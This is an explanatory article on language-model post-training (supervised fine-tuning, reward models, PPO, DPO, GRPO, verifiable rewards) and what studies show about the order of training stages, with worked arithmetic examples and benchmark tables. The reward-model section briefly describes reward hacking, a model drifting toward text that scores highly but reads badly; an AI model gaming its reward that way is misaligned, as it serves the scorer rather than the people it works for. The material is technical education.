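# Training language models with DPO, PPO, GRPO and process supervision in sequence: the pipelines and the evidence on order

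## The training methods and how they came to be run in sequence

In pretraining, developers train a large language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next one. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it turns the model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers usually do it in stages. Each stage is one training run with one method and one dataset, and it starts from a checkpoint, the model saved from the previous run.

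The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7% (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

People often conflate three questions about training in stages: whether another stage helps, whether it matters which stage comes first, and whether one mixed run, or several specialist models merged at the end, would work just as well. Answering them requires knowing what each method changes in the model.

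The running example uses three possible replies to a user who asks for 17 × 24. The correct answer adds 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408. The slip takes 17 × 4 to be 58 and ends at 398. The refusal politely says that the assistant can't help with that. Refusing is a silly reply to this question, but because it is a good reply to some others, the example also tracks how each method treats it.

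### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, called demonstrations. People write them, or another model does. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the token at position $t$, given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of every token in the demonstration, filler words as much as the "68".

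If the demonstration is the correct answer, SFT makes the model more likely to write the correct answer. It provides no information about the slip or the refusal, except that the probability the demonstration gains must come from other responses. SFT also does not account for the quality of the demonstration, so if a careless annotator had written the refusal, SFT would teach the model to refuse just as strongly.

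### Reward models and the KL penalty

People often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one. A preference pair records such a choice: one prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A reward model $r_\phi$ is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

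where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say an annotator preferred the correct answer to the refusal, and the reward model scores them 2 and 0. Then $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the loss is small, 0.13. With the scores the other way round the loss would be 2.13, and training would push them apart in the right direction. Only the difference enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero point.

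None of this touches the language model. It only produces a scorer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write responses that score well, under a restraint:

$$\max_{\theta} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of responses that the model itself samples. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards text that scores high but reads badly, which researchers call reward hacking.

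This objective has an exact solution, which matters for a later method. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and a refusal 0.7, with rewards of 2 and 0. The correct answer's probability rises to about 0.76 at $\beta = 1$, but only to about 0.34 at $\beta = 10$. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward.

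### PPO

Nobody can compute that solution directly for a real model, because it means summing over every possible response. So developers approach it by reinforcement learning: sample responses, score them, make the good ones likelier, repeat. The standard algorithm for years was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built it for simulated robots and Atari games. For each token, PPO maximises

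$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the response. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A second network, the value model, provides the expectation by learning alongside the first to predict the reward from a partial response.

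Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model wrote "68" with probability 0.30, and the advantage is positive. The objective grows until that probability reaches 0.36 and then stays flat, so raising it further on the same batch of samples gains nothing. If an update accidentally halves the probability of a good token, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the minimum selects it and its gradient raises the probability again. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, at most 0.74 with a KL penalty instead of clipping, and −0.39 with neither.

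RLHF with PPO restrains the model in two ways. Clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that produced the latest samples, and that version changes with each new batch. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference policy, which stays frozen for the whole stage.

Unlike SFT, PPO can make the slip in the running example less likely even if nobody has written it down or labelled it. If the model samples the slip and the reward model scores it below what the value model predicted, PPO lowers the probability of its tokens. However, PPO has to keep four models in memory at once, according to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*: the policy (the model in training), the reference, the reward model and the value model.

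### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of two of the four. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution above and turn it round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, the sum that nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the reward-model loss uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss gives

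$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log h(y_w) - \beta \log h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $h(y)$ compares a response's current probability with its probability under the reference policy. The language model serves as its own reward model. Its implicit score for a response is how much likelier the response has become since the start of the stage. At the first step the model equals the reference, so both scores are zero and every pair has the same loss of 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit scores still rank in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

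When DPO trains a model on pairs that prefer a correct answer to a refusal, the model learns to answer. DPO does not sample from the model during training, so a mistake the model would make appears in the training data only if someone includes it in a pair.

Because the DPO loss relies on differences, it can fall even when the correct answer becomes less likely. Suppose the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while that of the refusal falls from 0.70 to 0.07. The correct answer is now more likely relative to the refusal, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.60. The lost probability has gone to other text, possibly to the slip. Developers have patched this, as the Llama 3 recipe below shows.

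Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Lambert (2026), who has used DPO on several open models, is slightly less positive in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describing it as far simpler and cheaper, with about 80% or more of the final performance.

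### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling and drops the value model. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their complaint about PPO was that the value model is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train for text, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO takes its expectation from a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

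$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets this advantage. The method keeps PPO's clipped objective but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, whereas RLHF with PPO subtracts it from the reward.

A model attempts 17 × 24 eight times, receiving a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else. If three attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. If only one attempt succeeded, its advantage would be 2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Some later variants discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses one of these variants and also omits the KL penalty to encourage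 exploration, which leaves the starting checkpoint as the stage's only link to earlier training.

A reward of this kind gives 0 to both the refusal and the slip, so both become less likely. That is harmless for multiplication, but nothing in such a stage trains the model to keep refusing any request.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's outputs by checking the final answer or running the code against tests. The term specifies the kind of reward but not the algorithm, so RLVR can use PPO or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* instead trained a reward model on labels that came from checking answers. According to Lambert, the term RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 project, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. RLVR avoids one weakness of RLHF, its reliance on a learned stand-in for what people want, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers.

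Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each step. Under process supervision, a solution that correctly computes 17 × 20 = 340 but then writes 17 × 4 = 58 would get credit for the first step and a low score for the second. The model that scores the steps is called a process reward model.

The first results for GRPO came from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. DeepSeek's researchers trained it on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition-level MATH benchmark. It also rose on Chinese-language maths tests, although the reinforcement learning had used no data from them. The gain came from giving the right answer more consistently, as the share of problems the model solved at least once in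 many attempts (pass@k) did not improve.

### Where the training responses come from

The methods also differ in where their training responses come from. On-policy data are responses sampled during training from the current version of the model. Off-policy data come from an earlier version or another source. Wang and colleagues also distinguish offline data, which stay fixed throughout the run. SFT and ordinary DPO use offline data, while PPO and GRPO sample new responses during training.

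*DeepSeekMath* tests how much it matters to sample from the current model during training. It compares two versions of rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples several responses, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. One version drew all its samples from the initial SFT model, and the other drew them from the current model. Both used the same loss and correctness check. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two performed about equally early on, and then the on-policy version pulled clearly ahead. The early tie makes sense because the current model was still close to the SFT model, so their samples hardly differed. GRPO, which makes wrong answers less likely instead of just discarding them, did better still.

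DPO's theory assumes that the preference pairs came from the reference policy, but developers like to reuse public datasets that other models produced. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the resulting model as the reference, to narrow the mismatch. Running SFT and then DPO was therefore part of the method from the beginning.

| Method | What it needs | Samples from the model during training? | Lesson from 17 × 24 |
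|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | No | Write the correct answer |
| Reward model | Preference pairs | No | The correct answer scores above the refusal; the language model stays as it was |
| DPO | Preference pairs, a reference policy | No | The correct answer gains on the refusal |
| Rejection sampling | Prompts, a scorer or checker | Usually before each run | Imitate the best of the model's own attempts |
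| PPO | Prompts, a scorer or checker, a value model | Yes | Whatever beats expectations becomes likelier, the rest less likely |
| GRPO | Prompts, a scorer or checker | Yes, in groups | Attempts that beat the group's average become likelier, the rest less likely |

### The early chains, 2022 to 2024

The next three recipes are out of date. In November 2026, Lambert thought the structure of post-training had changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. But later recipes mostly rearrange the same parts.

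OpenAI's InstructGPT set the three-step pattern, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. In step one, the contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts. In step two, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on all the pairs from those rankings. In step three, the team used PPO to train the SFT model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. Steps two and three can be repeated with new comparisons, though most of the comparison data came from the SFT models.

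The order was largely fixed, because PPO needs the reward model, the reward model needs responses worth comparing, and SFT supplies them. The evaluation could show whether each addition helped, and the contractors' preferences indicated that it did. They ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt next, then SFT, and PPO highest. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

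The PPO stage also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. This is an early case of forgetting, in which a model loses in a later stage something it learned earlier. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the forgetting, without losing the contractors' approval, by mixing updates on pretraining text into the PPO stage, so that the two kinds of training ran together in that stage.

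Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) turned the three steps into a cycle. In a check of 180 examples, the team found that the SFT model's responses were often as good as the handwritten ones. It therefore stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved its annotation budget to preferences, collecting over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. In the reinforcement learning stage, the safety score took priority on risky prompts and on responses that the safety model rated as probably unsafe.

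The team built five successive versions from these. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, keeping the highest-reward response to each prompt. After that, it ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint. Rejection sampling explores more broadly because it draws many responses per prompt from one frozen model, while PPO draws one response per prompt from a model that already includes the previous update.

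Llama 2's published win rates rise from version to version, and the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. But later versions also had more preference data and better reward models, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding PPO at the end.

The team also saw forgetting. They trained the third version only on samples from the second, and the new version got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. The team reports that adding back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures.

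*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) replaced PPO with DPO and ran six rounds. In each round, the team collected new preferences and trained a reward model. They then sampled responses from the best available model, typically 10 to 30 per prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward. They ran SFT on these responses together with synthetic data, and finished with DPO. The team used the reward model only to select responses, not as a target for reinforcement learning. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

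The DPO stage used mainly the newest preference batches, which came from the best models of the previous round. The pairs were therefore fairly close to what the current model would write, which gave this offline training some of the benefit of on-policy data. The team added an SFT-like term on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, to stop their probability from falling. It also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss, because the loss pushes the probability of tokens common to both responses up and down at the same time, and the team had seen responses that repeated themselves or broke off abruptly.

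The Llama 3 team also found that a later stage can weaken a skill learned in an earlier one. SFT on short texts alone badly hurt the model's handling of very long documents, but making long-document examples 0.1% of the mix was enough to fix this. DPO on short texts did not cause the same harm, as long as the SFT model was good at long documents. The team suspected that this was because DPO takes fewer training steps, in which case the length of a stage may matter as much as its method.

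Training did not always continue from one round's model to the next. The Llama 2 team started each new version from the base model, and the Llama 3 paper likewise describes SFT as training the pretrained model. DPO or PPO did continue from the previous checkpoint within a round, but later rounds mainly inherited better samples, newer preference data and an improved reward model.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) shows that recipes since 2024 have differed in where they put DPO and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 runs them one after the other, while some later recipes have no DPO stage.

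## Why the order of stages could matter: the theory and a worked example

In the simplest mathematical account of training in stages, the order of the stages makes no difference. That account is unrealistic, but it is a useful baseline because each way real training departs from it is a possible reason for order to matter.

### The ideal case

Suppose every stage takes its starting model as the reference and trains until it reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the reference policy times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and penalty strengths $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, two stages turn the starting model $\pi_0$ into

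$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

The two terms in the exponent have the same sum in either order. A single run on the combined reward $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2$, with a penalty strength of 1, would produce the same model.

In this example, the model again chooses among the three replies to 17 × 24, starting with a probability of 0.5 for the refusal, 0.3 for the slip and 0.2 for the correct answer. Stage one rewards helpfulness, with factors of 1, 2 and 4 in the same order, so the slip gets some credit for attempting an answer. Stage two rewards avoiding false statements, with factors of 3, 1 and 3. The refusal gets the same factor as the correct answer because it contains no arithmetic errors.

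| | Refusal | Slip | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After stage one only | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| After stage two only | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| After both, in either order | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The last row comes from 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5, 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.2 × 4 × 3 = 2.4, each divided by their total of 4.5.

This works only if stage two uses the stage-one model as its reference. If stage two starts from the stage-one model but keeps the original model as its reference, its solution is 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, the same as if stage one had been skipped. The model then refuses more often than the original model did. Swapping the stages erases the effect of the accuracy training instead.

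*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the ideal case, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy from the same preference pairs. This requires that optimisation is exact, that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and that the network can represent the best policy. In practice, training with fresh samples usually gives better results. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on a summarisation task and found most support for the idea that judging a response is easier than writing one. On this explanation, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule.

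### Fixed pairs, short runs and missing penalties

DPO also changes the probabilities of responses outside its fixed set of pairs. These changes depend on how the network generalises from its current state, so the same pairs can have different effects at different points in the training sequence.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran two DPO stages in both orders on four preference datasets, resetting the reference model for each stage. They trained LoRA adapters (small add-on weights) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their main measure is the margin, which is DPO's implicit score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, always relative to the original model. In the ideal case margins add, so the effects of each stage alone should predict the result of running both.

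| Dataset | Objective | Sum of separate effects | Margin if trained first | Margin if trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
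| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

The simple theory predicts these results surprisingly well, as every result is within about 27% of the sum. Most objectives ended up slightly stronger when trained last, but harmlessness ended up stronger when trained first in both datasets that include it. Bhandari and colleagues used one random seed, so the smaller gaps may be noise. A higher average also doesn't mean that the model improved on more pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled, but the share of pairs on which the model improved on the original fell from 67% to 57%.

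In practice, training stages also stop long before they reach the exact solution. In reinforcement learning, how far an answer's probability has moved by then depends on how often the model sampled it. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 6% chance of appearing in 64 samples, while one with a probability of 0.1 almost certainly appears. An earlier stage can therefore determine whether the model ever samples the answer that a later stage is supposed to reward.

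Finally, many recipes have dropped the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples. When Lambert's team tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, training collapses became less severe but reward fell, so the team left it out. Without a penalty, $\beta$ is zero and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is undefined. The best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, and how close the model gets depends on how long the stage runs. What an earlier stage taught may then survive only as a preference among responses that tie for the top reward. In the example, an unpenalised stage two would eliminate the slip but could leave the refusal at 0.38 and the correct answer at 0.62, the same ratio as after stage one.

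### Forgetting, and why reinforcement learning does less of it

In the ideal case, a later stage weakens an earlier preference only if that stage's reward favours something else. Real networks can also lose abilities that the later stage neither rewards nor penalises, because many tasks use the same weights.

The amount of forgetting depends on the method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, some with SFT and others with GRPO (using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty). They then tested all the copies on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal.

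Across both methods, forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a toy image-classification task.

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might explain this: it learns from the model's own samples, and it also learns from wrong answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods. SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled throughout training, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, an offline relative of DPO that does learn from wrong answers, caused forgetting similar to that of ordinary SFT, so the model's own samples made the difference. There are many ways to write out a correct solution to 17 × 24, and on-policy training reinforces those the model already tends to use, while SFT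 on a demonstration may train it to use a quite different one. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed.

This favours putting offline stages early and on-policy stages late, so that the more destructive training happens when there is less earlier learning to lose. The argument is weaker for DPO than for SFT because SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference policy, and its wrong answers came from another model. DPO on pairs sampled from the current model might well cause less forgetting.

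Later work supports the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but not the idea that it causes none. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five visual reasoning tasks in a row. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% right after training on each task to 48.5% after training on all five. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

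Luo and colleagues also question whether KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. They prove that the KL divergence measured on an earlier task's own prompts bounds the loss on that task. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when the two tasks are similar. GRPO's usual penalty, which uses prompts from the new task, slowed learning and did not reliably improve retention across model sizes. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot-control models learn one task after another by on-policy reinforcement learning, and severe forgetting when they are trained with SFT instead. Task similarity may explain part of the disagreement.

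### Entropy and groups without a signal

With a right-or-wrong reward, success probability $p$ and group size $g$, the chance that a GRPO group carries no signal, because its responses all succeed or all fail, is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^g + (1-p)^g$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate on the prompt | 2% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no signal | 85% | 17% | 0.8% | 17% | 66% |

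The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a model's entropy matters as well as its average score. For example, two models might both average 50%. One succeeds half the time on every prompt, and fewer than 1% of its groups are wasted. The other nearly always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so it succeeds 95% of the time on half the prompts and 5% on the rest. It wastes 66% of its groups, which leaves it far less to learn from.

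Reinforcement learning itself lowers entropy. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted performance during RLVR with the formula $R = -a\exp(H) + b$, where $H$ is entropy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If this formula always held, performance could rise only as entropy fell and would peak at $b - a$ when entropy reached zero, so a model that started with low entropy would have little room to improve. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that performance can keep rising without a loss of entropy, and that the relationship between the two varies greatly by task.

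Forgetting can also remove the signal, even within one stage on a fixed dataset. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order led to more forgetting in all six settings, and in five of them it also left the model able to solve fewer problems in 64 attempts.

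In one GRPO run by Shen and colleagues, on puzzles that replace digits with letters, the model lost the ability to solve some training puzzles and then no longer produced any correct answers to reinforce. The share of prompts that gave a training signal fell to zero, and accuracy stalled at 31.8%. Accuracy reached 58.6% when they mixed earlier correct answers back into training.

### Two predictions about an early DPO stage

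By the same formula, running DPO before reinforcement learning could either help or hurt. If DPO raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 2% to 20%, the share of wasted groups falls from 85% to 17%, which gives reinforcement learning a better start. If it raises the rate on an easier prompt from 80% to 95%, the share rises from 17% to 66%, which leaves reinforcement learning with less variety to learn from. Both can happen in the same run. Which effect is larger depends partly on how hard the reinforcement learning prompts are, which developers can choose.

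A developer could test the competing predictions by running DPO on a copy of an SFT checkpoint, then applying the same reinforcement learning to the original and the copy.

| Measurement | If DPO gives a better start | If DPO removes needed variety |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | Higher with DPO | Lower with DPO, perhaps after an early lead |
| Pass@k for large k, before and after | As high or higher | Lower |
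| Entropy during reinforcement learning | Enough remains for steady gains | Low at the start, or collapses early |
| Groups without a signal | Fewer | More |

All of these measures are necessary because any one can be misleading on its own. A higher score after DPO may only mean that the model gives its usual answer more consistently, and high entropy may come from nonsensical outputs.

Some evidence suggests that DPO can give reinforcement learning a better start. In *Thomson*, a report on models for legal and other professional work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that reward@k, a counterpart of pass@k for graded rewards, was higher after DPO at every number of samples tested. The Olmo 3 team made a similar measurement using pass@k. DPO also took only about 1% of the training computation for Thomson's large model, compared with about 44% for reinforcement learning. However, Meta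 has warned that SFT and DPO can over-constrain a model before reinforcement learning.

Most direct evidence for lost variety concerns long SFT, so it applies to DPO only by analogy. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the same SFT data, then ran the same GRPO training from each checkpoint. The longest SFT gave the best score before GRPO, 18.7% against 15.1%, but about half the entropy. During GRPO, pass@10 peaked at 0.481 after the longest SFT, against 0.806 after the shortest.

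The lasting difference is smaller than that gap. With 128 samples per problem instead of 20, pass@10 after GRPO was 0.553 against 0.597, and GRPO had lowered it for every Qwen checkpoint, so the reinforcement learning setup was part of the problem. A larger DeepSeek model, which started with success rates of 35% to 41%, improved from every checkpoint. Adding entropy for its own sake did not help either. When Aphale and Liu changed SFT to spread some probability evenly over all tokens, the peak pass@10 of the longest-trained Qwen model fell to 0.214.

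Models can often recover from low entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared GRPO runs started from checkpoints before and after an entropy collapse. In two of three comparisons, the collapsed model nearly caught up, reaching 14.2% against 14.6% and 14.8% against 15.1%. Its accuracy started to fall again only after the most severe collapse.

A checkpoint's reward and entropy at the start of GRPO may not be enough to predict the outcome. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), two SFT checkpoints began the same GRPO procedure with similar reward and entropy. One ended with higher reward and rising entropy, while the other's entropy fell and only partly recovered. A convincing test of DPO and GRPO in both orders therefore has to run every stage and compare the finished models.

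## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: DPO before reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has run SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order on three successive families of models. It released the data, code and checkpoint from each stage, which makes this the best documented pipeline of its kind. The results are good evidence that each stage can improve a model, but much weaker evidence that DPO should come before reinforcement learning, because Ai2's main comparison has no run with DPO last.

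### Tülu 3: a large step and a small one

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 has since replaced this recipe with others that grew out of it. SFT used about 939,000 prompts. For the preference data, four models drawn from a pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response. Some pairs included an answer from Tülu's own SFT model, and DPO worked better when these on-policy answers were included.

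The team used a variant of DPO that divides each response's log ratio by its length in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log h(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log h(y_l)\right)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the same ratio as in the ordinary DPO loss. Without the division by length, a long response can build up a high implicit score from many tiny changes, which encourages wordiness. In an early trial, this variant was the only method that improved on the SFT checkpoint, averaging 57.3 against 55.7. PPO reached 55.5 and ordinary DPO 55.2. But the team tried six settings for the variant, with scores from 46.8 to 57.3, and only one or two for each of the other methods, so the ranking may reflect tuning as much as the methods themselves.

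A later test compared DPO and PPO on the same prompts, using a reward model trained on the same preference data for PPO. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two servers and the DPO run about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many server-hours. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought more work might well raise PPO's scores. It chose DPO for the preference stage because DPO needed less compute, and kept PPO for RLVR.

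The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 from the MATH training set, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct response received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one received 0. A response that reached the length limit before finishing received a penalty of 10. The team initialised PPO's value model from a reward model trained on the preference data, which worked better than starting it from the DPO checkpoint. Adding the reward model's scores to the reward made the results worse.

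| Benchmark | 8B after DPO | 8B after RLVR | 70B after DPO | 70B after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 68.7 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.1 | 55.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

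RLVR mostly improved performance on the tasks it was trained on. At 8B, it raised scores on all three targeted benchmarks, with small losses elsewhere. Some other 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to lose more on the remaining benchmarks. The team chose the final 8B checkpoint partly for its MATH and IFEval scores, which slightly inflates those two results.

DPO had raised the average score far more than RLVR did. In a companion table that scores one benchmark slightly differently, DPO raised the 8B model's average from 60.6 to 64.7. Over 40% of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares chat answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The 8B model's win rate rose from 12.4% to 33.5%. DPO was also faster, taking 10 hours on eight GPUs against 65 hours for RLVR.

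On benchmarks that the team did not consult during development, the 8B average rose from 29.9 after SFT to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. The 70B average rose from 41.0 after SFT to 44.4 after DPO and did not change after RLVR. The gain from DPO therefore carried over to new tests, while RLVR added little or nothing. Some of the learning was also narrow. The final 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but 24.3 on a similar test with constraints it had not seen.

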